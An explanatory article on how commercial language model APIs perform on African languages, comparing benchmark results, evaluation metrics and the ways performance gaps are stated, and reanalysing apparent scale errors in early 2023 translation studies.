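# How well commercial language model APIs serve African languages

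## Languages, APIs and the scores used to compare them

A commercial language model API (application programming interface) is a paid service through which a program sends text to a company's model and gets a result back. Businesses use them to answer customers, sort messages, translate documents and search archives. A developer in Dakar can buy the same service as a developer in Paris, usually at the same price, but the model often makes more mistakes in Wolof than in French or English. The size of the difference depends on the language, the task and how the researcher states it.

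### Chat and embedding APIs

A chat API returns written text in answer to a prompt, and this one interface serves nearly every task. To separate complaints from other mail, for example, a developer writes an instruction ("label this message as a complaint or not"), adds the message and reads the label from the reply. Researchers call this zero-shot use when the prompt contains no worked examples, and few-shot use when it contains a few. Because the reply is free text, it can have problems besides a wrong answer, such as being in the wrong language. In the *African Languages AI Safety Readiness Report*, Azime, Alabi and colleagues (2026) found that GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, reliably answered Swahili prompts in Swahili but often answered in English when prompted in Fon, Tigrinya or Bambara.

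An embedding API turns a text into a list of numbers, typically several hundred to a few thousand of them, and texts with similar meanings should get similar lists. The usual measure of likeness between two lists *a* and *b* is cosine similarity:

cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (|a| × |b|)

Here a · b is the sum of the products of matching numbers, and |a| is the square root of the sum of a's squares. A value near 1 means that the two lists point in nearly the same direction. A search engine can embed every document once, embed each question as it arrives and return the nearest documents, even when the question is in Hausa and the documents are in English. Bad embeddings are hard to spot because the API returns a list of the right length for any text. Many chatbots use embeddings to find passages for the chat model to answer from, so a poor search can give the model the wrong passage.

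OpenAI and Google sell both chat and embedding APIs. Other firms, such as Together AI, sell access to open models, whose weights anyone may download. Providers charge by the token, a piece of text that is often a word or part of a word. Chat APIs usually charge more per million tokens for output than for input, while embedding APIs charge only for input. The same sentence can take more tokens in one language than in another, so it can cost more to process at the same rate.

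These prices also limit testing. In *AfroBench* (2025), Ojo, Ogundepo and colleagues report spending about $2,500 each on Gemini 1.5 Pro and GPT-4o, and they give cost as a reason for testing so few systems. Companies rarely disclose their training data, and many test sets are public, so outside testers cannot rule out that a model's training data included the test questions.

### Africa's languages

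Azime and colleagues put the number of languages spoken in Africa at over 2,000. Other counts range from about 1,250 to more than 3,000 because linguists disagree about which varieties are dialects and which are separate languages. According to Ethnologue's *What continents have the most indigenous languages?*, only Asia has more languages, and the two continents together account for nearly two thirds of the world's total.

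The largest African language family, Niger–Congo, covers most of sub-Saharan Africa. It includes the Bantu languages, such as Swahili and Zulu, as well as Yoruba, Igbo and Wolof. Afroasiatic languages, including Hausa, Amharic, Somali and Arabic, are spoken across North Africa, the Sahel and the Horn. Nilo-Saharan has about 70 million speakers and includes Luo and Dinka. Linguists still debate whether Niger–Congo and Nilo-Saharan are true families, though benchmark papers tend to treat them as such. Most tested languages use the Latin alphabet, often with extra letters or tone marks. Amharic and Tigrinya use the Ge'ez script, and a few others use the Arabic, N'Ko or Tifinagh script.

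Eight languages come up again and again in the research:

| Language | Family or type | Usual script | First-language speakers (millions) | All speakers (millions) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nigerian Pidgin | English-based creole | Latin | 5 | 121 |
| Swahili | Niger–Congo (Bantu) | Latin | 4 | 95 |
| Hausa | Afroasiatic (Chadic) | Latin | 58 | 94 |
| Amharic | Afroasiatic (Semitic) | Ge'ez | 39 | 78 |
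| Yoruba | Niger–Congo (Volta–Niger) | Latin with tone marks | 48 | 53 |
| Igbo | Niger–Congo (Volta–Niger) | Latin with added marks | 34 | at least 34 |
| Zulu | Niger–Congo (Bantu) | Latin | 12 | 28 |
| Wolof | Niger–Congo (Senegambian) | Latin, sometimes Arabic | 8 | 18 |

Speaker counts are rough. Ojo and colleagues list Wolof at 5 million and Amharic at 57 million, well below the newer estimates in the table.

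Researchers also disagree about what to count as an African language. The full AfroBench includes four Arabic dialects, Afrikaans, Mozambican Portuguese and two creoles. Its smaller version, AfroBench-Lite, covers 14 African languages and excludes all of these. Azime and colleagues place Egyptian Arabic, Afrikaans and Nigerian Pidgin among the 15 languages they judge readiest for AI safety testing. The choice matters because some of the disputed languages have unusually large amounts of text available. By Azime and colleagues' count, Egyptian Arabic leads all African languages in Wikipedia articles, Moroccan Arabic leads in FineWeb2 (a large collection of web text), and Afrikaans is second in both.

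### What "low-resource" means

A high-resource language, such as English or French, has a large amount of digital text and labelled data. A low-resource language has little of either. Hausa is considered low-resource and Italian is not, although Hausa has more speakers.

Researchers use "low-resource" more loosely than that definition. *The Zeno's Paradox of 'Low-Resource' Languages* (2024), a review of how papers use the term, found definitions based on four different things: social and political circumstances, human and digital resources, artifacts such as data and linguistic descriptions, and how much say speakers have over the technology. Massoud and Ahmadi (2026), in *ABAQUS*, searched the titles and abstracts of 80,314 papers in the field's main archive and found the label, or one like it, applied to 1,073 languages, some with a few hundred speakers and some with over a billion.

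Massoud and Ahmadi then scored 8,168 languages from 0 to 100 on their presence in text collections, models, benchmarks, grammars, dictionaries and parallel data (the same sentences in two languages). The rank correlation between that score and speaker population was 0.456, where 1 would mean an identical ordering and 0 no relation. Welsh and Basque score far higher than their populations would predict because institutions and communities built resources for them. Some of the mismatch comes from how researchers label data. Malay, with roughly 250 million speakers by the paper's count, scores only 24 because most of its data is filed under Indonesian. The score also ignores the quantity of data, so a language with a few pages in a web collection gets the same credit as one with gigabytes.

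African languages differ most from one another in how much text is available. Ojo and colleagues report over 2.4 gigabytes of Swahili text in one large web collection and about 5 megabytes of Wolof. The collection therefore has nearly 500 times as much Swahili as Wolof, though Swahili has only about five times as many speakers.

Tests are even scarcer. FLORES-200 consists of the same sentences translated into about 200 languages, and several other benchmarks are based on it. Azime and colleagues count 57 African languages in it. Most other African languages have no standard score.

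### Accuracy, F1, BLEU and chrF

Accuracy is the share of answers that are right. It can flatter a system when one label is much commoner than the others, which is why many classification studies report F1 instead. Suppose that a phone company receives ten messages in Hausa, three of them complaints. A model flags two messages as complaints and is right about one. It has also correctly passed over six of the seven ordinary messages, so its accuracy is 7 out of 10, or 70%. Its precision on complaints (the share of its flags that are correct) is 1/2, and its recall (the share of true complaints that it found) is 1/3. F1 combines the two:

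F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) = 0.4

A model that never flagged anything would also score 70% accuracy, but its F1 for complaints would be 0. The first model's F1 for ordinary messages, calculated the same way as for complaints, is 0.8. Its macro-F1, the plain average over the two labels, is then 0.6, and its weighted F1, which weights each label by how common it is, is 0.68. The same ten answers can therefore score 70, 60 or 68 out of 100, and papers do not always make clear which measure they report.

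Translation needs another sort of score, since a sentence has many acceptable renderings. BLEU compares the output with a reference translation by counting shared word sequences:

BLEU = BP × (p₁ × p₂ × p₃ × p₄)^(1/4)

Here p₁ is the share of single words in the output that also occur in the reference, and p₂, p₃ and p₄ are the same shares for sequences of two, three and four words. No word or sequence is counted more often than it occurs in the reference. The fourth root of the product is the geometric mean of the four shares. BP, the brevity penalty, stops a system from scoring well by writing only a few words that are likely to match. It equals 1 if the output is at least as long as the reference, and e^(1 − r/c) otherwise, where r is the length of the reference and c the length of the output.

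If the reference is "the clinic opens at eight every morning" and the output is "the clinic opens at nine every morning", six of seven words match, as do four of six pairs, two of five triples and one of four sequences of four words. BLEU is about 0.49, which many papers would print as 49. An output with "8" in place of "eight" would get the same score, even though it gives the correct time. Researchers normally compute BLEU over a whole test set, which reduces the effect of such cases, but the score still doesn't account for which words matter.

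BLEU is especially harsh on languages that pack a phrase into one word. In Swahili *nitakupigia* means "I will call you" and *nitampigia* means "I will call him or her". Under BLEU the second earns nothing against the first. The chrF score gives partial credit, because it compares sequences of one to six characters. With P for average precision and R for average recall over those sequences, the standard version is

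chrF = 5 × P × R / (4 × P + R)

which weights recall more heavily than precision. A variant, chrF++, also counts single words and word pairs. Ojo and colleagues chose chrF++ as a compromise. They note that scores based on overlap sometimes agree poorly with human judges, but newer measures, which rely on trained models, do not cover many of the languages they tested.

None of these translation scores can be compared directly across target languages. A BLEU of 30 into Zulu and a BLEU of 30 into French may not mean equal quality, since an error in one long Zulu word lowers the score as much as an error in a short French one. Scores for translation into English are easier to compare. On FLORES-200, for example, translations from Wolof and from French are scored against the same English references.

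### Ways of stating a gap

One way to measure the gap between two languages is to subtract one score from the other, which gives a difference in points. Ojo and colleagues had GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model from April 2025, sort sentences by topic. It scored 89.7 in English and averaged 84.8 across the 14 African languages of AfroBench-Lite, a gap of 4.9 points. The table shows this result alongside two others for the same model.

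| Task | English | African average | Gap (points) | Share of English score | Errors per English error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Topic classification | 89.7 | 84.8 | 4.9 | 95% | 1.48 |
| Reading comprehension | 73.9 | 64.8 | 9.1 | 88% | 1.35 |
| Mathematics | 82.4 | 59.9 | 22.5 | 73% | 2.28 |

A company could truthfully advertise 95% of English performance on topic classification. A critic could say, of the same result, that speakers of African languages get about one and a half times as many errors. Even the ranking of tasks can flip. In points, the gap in reading comprehension is nearly twice the gap in topic classification, but counted in errors, topic classification is the worse of the two. (The error column treats each score as a share of correct answers. If the score is an F1, its distance from 100 is only a rough guide to the number of mistakes.)

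Guessing can also inflate the ratio of African-language to English scores on multiple-choice tests. On a test of school and professional knowledge with four options per question, GPT-4.1 scored 71.4 in English and 60.2 in the African languages, or 84% of the English score. Random guessing would score 25, and subtracting that from both scores lowers the ratio to 76%.

Small gaps between scores can also be due to chance. The topic test has 204 sentences per language, so 4.9 points is ten sentences, and a score near 90 has a sampling error of about four points either way. Averaging over 14 languages reduces the error, and using the same sentences in every language helps, but chance could explain much of a five-point gap for Igbo alone.

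An average score also depends on which languages it covers. Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash averaged 84.9 on topic classification across the 14 languages of AfroBench-Lite. Azime and colleagues compared it and two other models on the same topic dataset in many more African languages, and none of the three averaged above 74.9. Differences in prompts and scoring may explain part of that drop, but the wider set also includes many languages with far less text available than Swahili or Hausa.

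### English, French or a trained baseline

A gap against English shows how far a model falls short of its performance in the language its makers have usually served best. For someone in Dakar who could run a service in either Wolof or French, the gap against French is more useful. French also suits comparisons of translation from English, where an English-to-English score would make no sense. An average over a group of high-resource languages can also serve as the baseline. In Azime and colleagues' comparison, the three models averaged between 59.9 and 74.9 on topic classification in African languages, and between 85.1 and 88.2 in the languages of western, northern and southern Europe.

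Comparing an API with a fine-tuned baseline is more practical because it shows which is the better tool for a task in a given language. The baseline is a smaller model that researchers have trained on labelled examples of that task. Ojo and colleagues used AfroXLMR, a model adapted to African languages, as the baseline for GPT-4o. On intent classification, which means assigning a request such as "freeze account" to one of 40 purposes, AfroXLMR scored 93.7 in African languages and GPT-4o scored 74.0. On the 14 languages of AfroBench-Lite, GPT-4o scored only 7.8 points lower on that task than it did in English.

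The result was reversed for natural language inference, which asks whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. GPT-4o beat the trained baseline by about three points, 64.3 to 61.4, but scored nearly 23 points lower than it did in English. The comparison with English alone would make intent classification look like the safer task to give the API, but a much smaller trained model did that task far better. Training such a model requires labelled examples, which don't exist for most African languages.

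## The first tests of commercial APIs in 2023

OpenAI released ChatGPT at the end of November 2022, and within two months researchers were testing it in African languages. In *How Good Are Commercial Large Language Models on African Languages?*, Ojo and Ogueji (2023) compared two commercial systems across eight languages between 22 January and 5 February 2023. They called the work preliminary and presented it at a workshop. Both belonged to Masakhane, a network of researchers who build language technology for African languages. Ojo and colleagues followed the study in 2025 with AfroBench, which covers 64 languages and 15 tasks.

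The models tested in the 2023 study are long out of date. Its most striking result, that ChatGPT could barely translate African languages, probably comes from a mix-up of scales.

### What Ojo and Ogueji tested

The two systems were ChatGPT and Classify, a service from the Canadian company Cohere. A developer sends Classify a few labelled examples and a new text, and gets a label back. Classify ran on Cohere's multilingual embedding model, which covered 100 languages, 15 of them African.

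Ojo and Ogueji describe both systems as APIs, but for ChatGPT this is probably wrong. On 9 February, four days after Ojo and Ogueji's experiments ended, Abbott, Dossou and Mbuya (2023) explained in *Comparing Africa-centric Models to OpenAI's GPT3.5* that they had tested a related model because ChatGPT had no API yet. Hendy, Abdelrehim and colleagues (2023) did use ChatGPT that month for *How Good Are GPT Models at Machine Translation?*, but they were Microsoft researchers and reached it through the company's cloud service. Ojo and Ogueji most likely pasted their prompts into the ChatGPT website by hand, since their footnote for ChatGPT links to that site and they twice mention how tedious it was to collect its answers.

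The ChatGPT half of the study shows what the public could get from the chat page in early 2023, which may differ a little from what developers could get through the API later that year. Website users cannot fix settings that developers control through an API, such as the randomness of each answer, and OpenAI could change the model behind the page from one day to the next.

### Topic classification

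For the classification test, Ojo and Ogueji took news headlines in five languages from two existing datasets. Each headline belonged to one of five topics, or six in Somali. Both systems saw two labelled examples per topic, then sorted 100 headlines drawn at random from the test set. Ojo and Ogueji repeated the test with a second random draw of examples and headlines and averaged the two F1 scores. For comparison, they gave the best published result in each language, which came from fine-tuned models.

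| Language | Cohere Classify (F1) | ChatGPT (F1) | Fine-tuned baseline (F1) | ChatGPT's shortfall (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hausa | 43.2 | 77.9 | 91.2 | 13.3 |
| Malagasy | 35.0 | 51.1 | 67.3 | 16.2 |
| Nigerian Pidgin | 48.8 | 73.4 | 82.2 | 8.8 |
| Somali | 28.4 | 51.3 | 79.9 | 28.6 |
| Zulu | 24.8 | 54.8 | 79.6 | 24.8 |

ChatGPT beat Cohere in every language and lost to the fine-tuned baseline in every language. How much of this could be luck? Each score rests on about 200 answers. If F1 is treated as a plain share of correct answers, its standard error is

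√(p × (1 − p) / n)

where p is the score as a fraction and n the number of answers. With p = 0.5 and n = 200 this comes to 3.5 points, so the usual 95% margin is about seven points either way. Most of the differences between systems are far larger than that, though ChatGPT's shortfall in Pidgin only just exceeds its own margin of about six points. The difference between ChatGPT's scores in Somali and Zulu is well within the noise. These margins cover only the choice of headlines. The choice of worked examples also affects the result, and two draws are too few to show by how much.

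Cohere's score in Zulu is close to what guessing would earn. Guessing among five topics would average 20%, and on 200 headlines it would score 24.8% or more about one time in twenty. In Somali, where guessing among six topics would average about 17%, Cohere's 28.4% is clearly better than chance but still too low for commercial use.

Cohere's highest score was for Pidgin, even though the company did not list Pidgin as a supported language and did list Zulu, Somali, Hausa and Malagasy. Ojo and Ogueji attributed this to Pidgin's similarity to English, which dominates the text that companies train on.

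Cohere's Classify had only ten labelled Zulu headlines to learn from, while the fine-tuned models had full training sets. Its low score might mean that Cohere's model represented Zulu badly, or that ten examples are too few to teach five topics in any language. A run on English headlines with ten examples would have helped to separate these explanations, but the study has no English baseline.

In a later study, *How good are Large Language Models on African Languages?* (November 2023), Ojo, Ogueji and colleagues tested GPT-4 on a larger news dataset that included English and French. GPT-4 scored 84.7 in English. The paper gives its average over 14 African languages as 85.6, but the 14 scores in the table average 83.6. Either average is within about a point of the English score, so GPT-4 did about as well in the African languages as in English. Comparing it only with the fine-tuned model,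 which averaged 92.7, about nine points above the 83.6, would have made GPT-4 look bad at African languages. It is unknown whether ChatGPT also did about as well in African languages as in English in January 2023, because Ojo and Ogueji did not test it in English.

### Translation scores below 1

For translation, Ojo and Ogueji sampled 100 news sentences in each of five languages and had ChatGPT translate them into and out of English, with no worked examples. They left out Cohere because its text generation worked only in English at the time. They reported BLEU scores below 1.0 for ChatGPT in every language and both directions. The best trained translation systems scored between 14 and 45 on the same dataset.

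Read literally, this means ChatGPT produced almost nothing that matched the reference translations. The authors found the result very surprising. They printed three sample translations each for Yoruba and Pidgin and noticed that the Pidgin ones were closer in meaning to the references than the BLEU scores suggested. They attributed this to BLEU's reliance on word overlap.

But BLEU is not the culprit, as a calculation by hand shows. The first Pidgin sample is a sentence about an election official who reassures the nation on live television during an internet blackout. ChatGPT's English version differs from the reference in only a few places. It has "the polls had closed" where the reference has "polls closed", for instance, and "center" where the reference has "centre". Counting punctuation marks as words, it is 35 words long and the reference is 33, so there is no brevity penalty. The matches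 are:

- 30 of 35 single words
- 24 of 34 pairs
- 19 of 33 sequences of three
- 16 of 32 sequences of four

BLEU = (30/35 × 24/34 × 19/33 × 16/32)^(1/4) ≈ 0.646

That is about 65 on the usual scale of 0 to 100, a very high score. Even the untranslated Pidgin sentence would score about 27 against the English reference, because the two languages share so many words.

Suppose that this sentence was one of the 100 scored, and that ChatGPT's other 99 outputs were about as long but had no matching words. Each of the four shares would fall to a hundredth of its value, and BLEU for the whole test would be about 0.65 out of 100. The printed score for Pidgin to English is 0.22. To reach a figure that low, the other 99 outputs would have to match nothing and average about 100 words each, which is far too long for news sentences. ChatGPT also did not fail on all the others, since the second printed sample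 scores about 15 by the same method. Pooled, the three samples score about 32.

The ChatGPT scores are most likely on a scale of 0 to 1, while the scores beside them are on a scale of 0 to 100. If so, Pidgin to English is 22 rather than 0.22, which is reasonably close to the 32 for three sentences chosen at random. Results for other languages at the time also support this explanation. Hendy and colleagues measured ChatGPT at 33.4 from German to English that February, level with the best system in an annual translation competition. A score of 0.22 for Pidgin would be about 150 times lower, which seems implausible for the same product.

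The rescaling is an inference. Ojo and Ogueji calculated BLEU with SacreBLEU, a standard tool that normally reports scores from 0 to 100, so someone would have had to convert the numbers. The PDF and HTML versions of the paper give the same figures, without a correction. The November study used the same translation dataset but reported chrF scores, on the usual scale of 0 to 100. The table below shows the printed and rescaled BLEU scores.

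| Direction | ChatGPT, as printed | ChatGPT × 100 (inferred) | Best trained system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Luganda to English | 0.16 | 16 | 30.9 |
| English to Luganda | 0.13 | 13 | 25.8 |
| Pidgin to English | 0.22 | 22 | 45.2 |
| English to Pidgin | 0.20 | 20 | 35.0 |
| Swahili to English | 0.18 | 18 | 39.3 |
| English to Swahili | 0.15 | 15 | 30.7 |
| Yoruba to English | 0.10 | 10 | 24.4 |
| English to Yoruba | 0.12 | 12 | 14.4 |
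| Zulu to English | 0.31 | 31 | 40.3 |
| English to Zulu | 0.26 | 26 | 22.9 |

On the rescaled reading of the translation scores, ChatGPT's average is about three fifths of the trained systems' average, which makes it a weak translator but not a useless one. Ojo and Ogueji's main conclusion, that ChatGPT did better at classification than at translation, then becomes much milder, because its classification average was 77% of the fine-tuned baseline's.

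Two rows are hard to reconcile with the rescaling. With the rescaled scores, ChatGPT would have beaten the best trained system from English to Zulu, which no other test of the period would lead one to expect. The Yoruba samples are also much worse than a score of 10 suggests. A sentence about corals that expel algae when the water gets too hot was translated as a description of water filling a container, and one about attacks on women as a rule about covering one's head in public. None of the three English outputs shares any three-word sequence with its reference, so on their own they would score 0. When translating into Yoruba, ChatGPT produced misspelled and ungrammatical text and sometimes left out the tone marks. Three sentences are too few to establish the score for a hundred, but a reader of these samples would conclude that ChatGPT could not translate Yoruba.

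### GPT-3.5 in Zulu

Ojo and Ogueji were somewhat reassured that Abbott and colleagues had reported an equally dismal translation result in a blog post for the South African company Lelapa AI. Abbott and colleagues tested GPT-3.5 only on Zulu, and described it as the same model as ChatGPT without the dialogue training.

Abbott and colleagues gave GPT-3.5 two tasks. One was named entity recognition, which means picking out the people, organisations, places and dates in a text. GPT-3.5 scored an F1 of 87, while three much smaller models adapted to African languages scored 86.3, 88.4 and 91.5. GPT-3.5's score is respectable, but a customer might not get the same result from a prompt. Abbott and colleagues write that all the models were fine-tuned on the dataset, and this may include GPT-3.5. Later results make that plausible. In a November 2023 study by Ojo and colleagues, GPT-4 averaged only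 55.6 on a related dataset in several African languages when prompted with a single worked example.

GPT-3.5 got a BLEU of 0 ("very close to 0" in the paper's words) when translating into and out of Zulu. M2M100, an open translation model, scored 21.2 into Zulu and 38.0 out of it. Here the printed examples match GPT-3.5's score. It turned a remark about helping people at an institution into one about using plant material, and a sentence about Tanzania's energy laws into one about South Africa.

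But Abbott and colleagues must have put GPT-3.5's chrF on a scale of 0 to 1 and M2M100's on a scale of 0 to 100, the same kind of slip as in Ojo and Ogueji's table. From Zulu to English, they give GPT-3.5 a chrF of 0.22 and M2M100 55.5. A score of 0.22 out of 100 is practically impossible for any English text, however wrong. For example, 44 of the 57 letters in the sentence about plant material match letters in the reference. Because chrF averages over sequences of one to six characters, single letters alone would earn that sentence about 12 out of 100.

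This makes it more plausible that Ojo and Ogueji's paper contains the same mistake, since both groups were working on the same translation dataset at almost the same time. But the two studies now disagree on Zulu. Abbott and colleagues found a BLEU near zero from Zulu to English, with similarly poor outputs, while Ojo and Ogueji's figure for ChatGPT, once rescaled, is 31. The difference in models may explain some of the gap, but hardly all of it.

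### ChatGPT in 203 languages

Robinson, Ogayo and colleagues ran a much larger test in *ChatGPT MT*, published in September 2023. They used OpenAI's API to translate 1,012 sentences from FLORES-200 from English into 203 other languages and dialects. They didn't test translation into English because the English sentences come from Wikipedia, which OpenAI's models had probably seen in training. Their main baseline was NLLB, an open model that Meta built for translation.

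NLLB had a higher chrF++ score than ChatGPT in 169 of the 201 languages where the two could be compared. ChatGPT did especially badly on African languages. The table shows a selection of the scores, with ChatGPT's coming from a prompt without examples.

| Target language | ChatGPT (BLEU) | ChatGPT (chrF++) | NLLB (chrF++) | ChatGPT minus NLLB (chrF++ points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| French | 56.4 | 71.1 | 69.7 | +1.4 |
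| Swahili | 38.0 | 60.1 | 58.6 | +1.5 |
| Somali | 8.1 | 29.4 | 43.0 | −13.6 |
| Zulu | 6.7 | 25.2 | 53.3 | −28.1 |
| Hausa | 6.2 | 22.2 | 53.5 | −31.3 |
| Amharic | 3.5 | 10.0 | 39.4 | −29.4 |
| Yoruba | 2.5 | 11.4 | 25.5 | −14.1 |
| Wolof | 2.1 | 10.6 | 29.7 | −19.1 |
| Luganda | 1.6 | 11.6 | 39.8 | −28.2 |

NLLB scored 53.3 in Zulu on the same sentences with the same references, so most of ChatGPT's shortfall must come from its translations, not from Zulu being hard to score. Swahili was the main exception. ChatGPT translated into Swahili slightly better than NLLB did, by about the same margin as in French.

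Do these results fit the rescaled reading of Ojo and Ogueji's table? Only in part. Four of their five languages appear in both studies:

| English into | Ojo and Ogueji, as printed (BLEU) | Ojo and Ogueji × 100 (BLEU) | Robinson and colleagues (BLEU) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swahili | 0.15 | 15 | 38.0 |
| Zulu | 0.26 | 26 | 6.7 |
| Yoruba | 0.12 | 12 | 2.5 |
| Luganda | 0.13 | 13 | 1.6 |

Taken literally, Ojo and Ogueji's scores are too low everywhere, by a factor of 12 in Luganda and about 250 in Swahili. Rescaled, they are too low in Swahili by a factor of two and a half, and too high in the other three languages by factors of four to eight. The studies used different sentences, split text into words differently for BLEU, and probably tested different versions of ChatGPT, so some disagreement is normal, but these differences would not normally move Swahili from by far the best of the four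 languages to a distant second behind Zulu. Rescaling explains the Pidgin and Swahili rows far better than the literal reading does, but the Zulu, Yoruba and Luganda rows remain unexplained. It is safest to stop citing the figure of "less than 1.0" and to avoid using the rescaled table to rank languages.

Robinson and colleagues also trained a model to predict ChatGPT's performance relative to NLLB from seven features of each language, including its script, its family and its number of Wikipedia pages. The number of Wikipedia pages was the most important feature, scoring 0.51 on a scale where the scores of all the features add up to 1. The number of tokens per sentence came next at 0.16. Membership of the Niger–Congo family scored 0.05, the highest of any language family. The group in which ChatGPT lagged furthest behind NLLB was Niger–Congo languages with fewer than 3,707 Wikipedia pages.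 These are correlations, and the number of Wikipedia pages is only a proxy for the amount of text in each language in OpenAI's training data, which the company had not disclosed.

Part of the shortfall came from ChatGPT not writing in the requested language. Robinson and colleagues trained a program to identify the language of each output. Across all the languages, it classified only 72% of ChatGPT's outputs as being in the right one, or 83% when the prompt included five worked examples. (The figure for NLLB was 91%, and some of its apparent errors may have been misclassifications.) But the examples barely improved quality, raising the average chrF++ score by less than a point. In Santali, an Indian language, they led ChatGPT to imitate the script without producing meaningful text.

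GPT-4 did better than ChatGPT, but cost limited its test to 20 languages, four of them from sub-Saharan Africa. With five examples in the prompt, GPT-4 raised the chrF++ score from ChatGPT's 22.4 to 40.3 in Hausa, from 16.3 to 27.7 in Igbo, from 16.3 to 29.2 in Shona and from 6.7 to 24.1 in Swati. The average gain was 14.9 points in these four languages, 6.5 across all 20 and 0.4 in French. GPT-4 still scored 13 to 19 points below NLLB in all four. Translating the 1,012 sentences cost an estimated $26 on average with GPT-4, against $1.32 for ChatGPT with the same prompt and nine cents for a smaller version of NLLB on a rented processor.

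## Classification and comprehension benchmarks

The 2023 tests covered one or two tasks each, and several had no English score for comparison. Over the next two years researchers, many of them from Masakhane, assembled larger collections that test models on the same questions in English and in African languages. On these, commercial models label short texts in the larger African languages nearly as well as in English, but do much worse when an answer depends on every part of a text. It is harder to tell whether the gap is closing, because some published English scores are implausibly low.

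### How AfroBench works

Ojo and colleagues assembled AfroBench from 22 datasets, almost all of which already existed. In some of its 15 tasks, the model picks a label, such as the topic of a sentence or the sentiment of a tweet. In others, it tags every word, answers questions about a passage, solves arithmetic problems, summarises news or translates. Ojo and colleagues added one new task, in which the model restores missing accents and tone marks to sentences in Yoruba, Igbo, Wolof, Fon or Ghomálá'.

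Ojo and colleagues tested ten open models and two commercial ones, GPT-4o (the August 2024 version) and Gemini 1.5 Pro. They ran each model on every task with five differently worded prompts, or three where the output is a longer text, and the headline score is the one from the model's best prompt. This keeps one badly worded prompt from lowering a model's score, but it also gives a higher score than a developer with a single prompt should expect, because they chose the best prompt by looking at the test results. The size of the effect depends on the task. In topic classification, GPT-4o's best prompt scored 74.8 and its average over the five prompts was 73.3. In hate speech detection, its best prompt scored 63.5 and its average was 49.5.

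Comparing results across tasks in the full AfroBench is risky because each task covers a different set of languages. The main topic classification dataset covers more than 50, while the natural language inference and knowledge datasets cover about 16. AfroBench-Lite avoids this problem by using the same 14 African languages, plus English, in all seven of its tasks.

### The gap by task

The table gives GPT-4o's scores on six of the seven AfroBench-Lite tasks. It omits translation, which needs different scores and a different baseline. The last column is the ratio of the two scores after the score expected from random guessing is subtracted from each.

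| Task | Answer required | English | African average | Gap (points) | Share of English score above guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Topic classification | One of 7 topics | 89.2 | 83.0 | 6.2 | 92% |
| Intent classification | One of 40 purposes | 86.2 | 78.4 | 7.8 | 91% |
| Reading comprehension | One of 4 answers | 84.3 | 70.3 | 14.0 | 76% |
| Natural language inference | One of 3 relations | 89.2 | 66.3 | 22.9 | 59% |
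| Knowledge questions | One of 4 answers | 88.0 | 63.1 | 24.9 | 60% |
| Mathematics | A number | 88.8 | 57.3 | 31.5 | 65% |

GPT-4o averaged 85.1 in English and 66.0 in the African languages across all seven tasks, a gap of 19.1 points. The introduction to the AfroBench paper gives the gap as more than 25 points, which doesn't match the paper's own table.

Measured in points, the gap in mathematics is five times the gap in topic classification, partly because of guessing. A model that understood nothing would still get a third of the inference questions and a quarter of the knowledge questions right by guessing, but almost none of the mathematics questions. After correcting for guessing, the results for inference, knowledge and mathematics are about equally bad, and far behind those for the two labelling tasks.

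Topic labelling holds up well because a sentence usually contains several clues to its topic. A model that recognises only the Hausa words for "hospital" and "vaccine" can label a sentence as health, and names and loanwords help too. Inference is harder because a model that misses a single negation can mistake a contradiction for an entailment. In arithmetic problems, every clause tends to matter. Ojo and colleagues give a Yoruba problem in which Ryan plants two flowers a day for 15 days and five fail to grow. GPT-4o answered 30, multiplying correctly but ignoring the last clause.

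A toy calculation shows how large the effect can be. Suppose that a text has four informative phrases and that a model understands each with probability 0.9, independently of the others. If any one phrase is enough to identify the topic, the model has what it needs with probability

1 − 0.1⁴ = 0.9999

If the question requires all four phrases, the probability is

0.9⁴ ≈ 0.66

Real texts are messier than this, but the same modest weakness in reading can have little effect on topic labels and still cause wrong answers to a third of word problems.

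It would be easy to conclude that models reason badly in African languages, but the knowledge questions count against that. They come from *IrokoBench*, where Adelani, Ojo and colleagues (2024), in *IrokoBench*, broke GPT-4o's results down by school subject over 16 African languages:

| Subject | English | African average | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elementary mathematics | 88.0 | 75.1 | 12.9 |
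| Global facts | 67.0 | 48.0 | 19.0 |
| International law | 90.0 | 66.9 | 23.1 |
| High-school geography | 93.0 | 55.6 | 37.4 |
| High-school microeconomics | 98.0 | 54.3 | 43.7 |

Mathematics has the smallest gap here but the largest in the previous table. Adelani and colleagues suggest that choosing among four options is easier than producing an answer. The knowledge questions are also little more than a third as long as the word problems, so there is less to misread. Digits also look much the same in every language.

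In microeconomics, by contrast, GPT-4o answered 98 of 100 English questions correctly, so its errors in African languages come from the vocabulary rather than the subject. Adelani and colleagues point out that African schools teach many of the subjects in the original English test only in English or French, which makes technical questions very hard to translate. They chose five subjects that they thought would be easier to translate, but an economics question in Twi or Wolof may still use terms that few speakers have ever met. Some of the 44-point gap may therefore come from the test rather than the model. Scores from native speakers on the same translated questions would help to show how much.

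### Differences between languages

*IrokoBench* consists of three sets of English test questions in African languages. There are 600 inference pairs, 500 knowledge questions and 250 mathematics problems per language. Professional translators did the work over about two months, and a coordinator for each language reviewed it before the translators received their pay. (A seventeenth language, Vai, has only the mathematics problems, and the averages leave it out.)

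GPT-4o scored highest of the 16 models that Adelani and colleagues prompted for *IrokoBench*. It averaged 59.0 in the African languages, 27.9 points below its English score of 86.9 and 19.1 below its French score of 78.1. The gap with English is larger than in AfroBench-Lite because *IrokoBench* has only the three hard tasks.

The African average of 59.0 describes hardly any individual language. The table shows a selection.

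| Language | Inference | Knowledge | Mathematics | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 89.2 | 87.4 | 84.0 | 86.9 |
| French | 82.3 | 83.2 | 68.8 | 78.1 |
| Swahili | 71.5 | 77.4 | 78.8 | 75.9 |
| Hausa | 75.2 | 67.2 | 64.8 | 69.1 |
| Igbo | 68.2 | 67.2 | 57.6 | 64.3 |
| Zulu | 67.5 | 68.2 | 57.2 | 64.3 |
| Amharic | 71.8 | 59.8 | 57.6 | 63.1 |
| Yoruba | 64.5 | 61.2 | 62.0 | 62.6 |
| Twi | 55.8 | 43.2 | 31.2 | 43.4 |
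| Wolof | 52.7 | 37.8 | 28.0 | 39.5 |
| Ewe | 45.0 | 33.6 | 8.8 | 29.1 |

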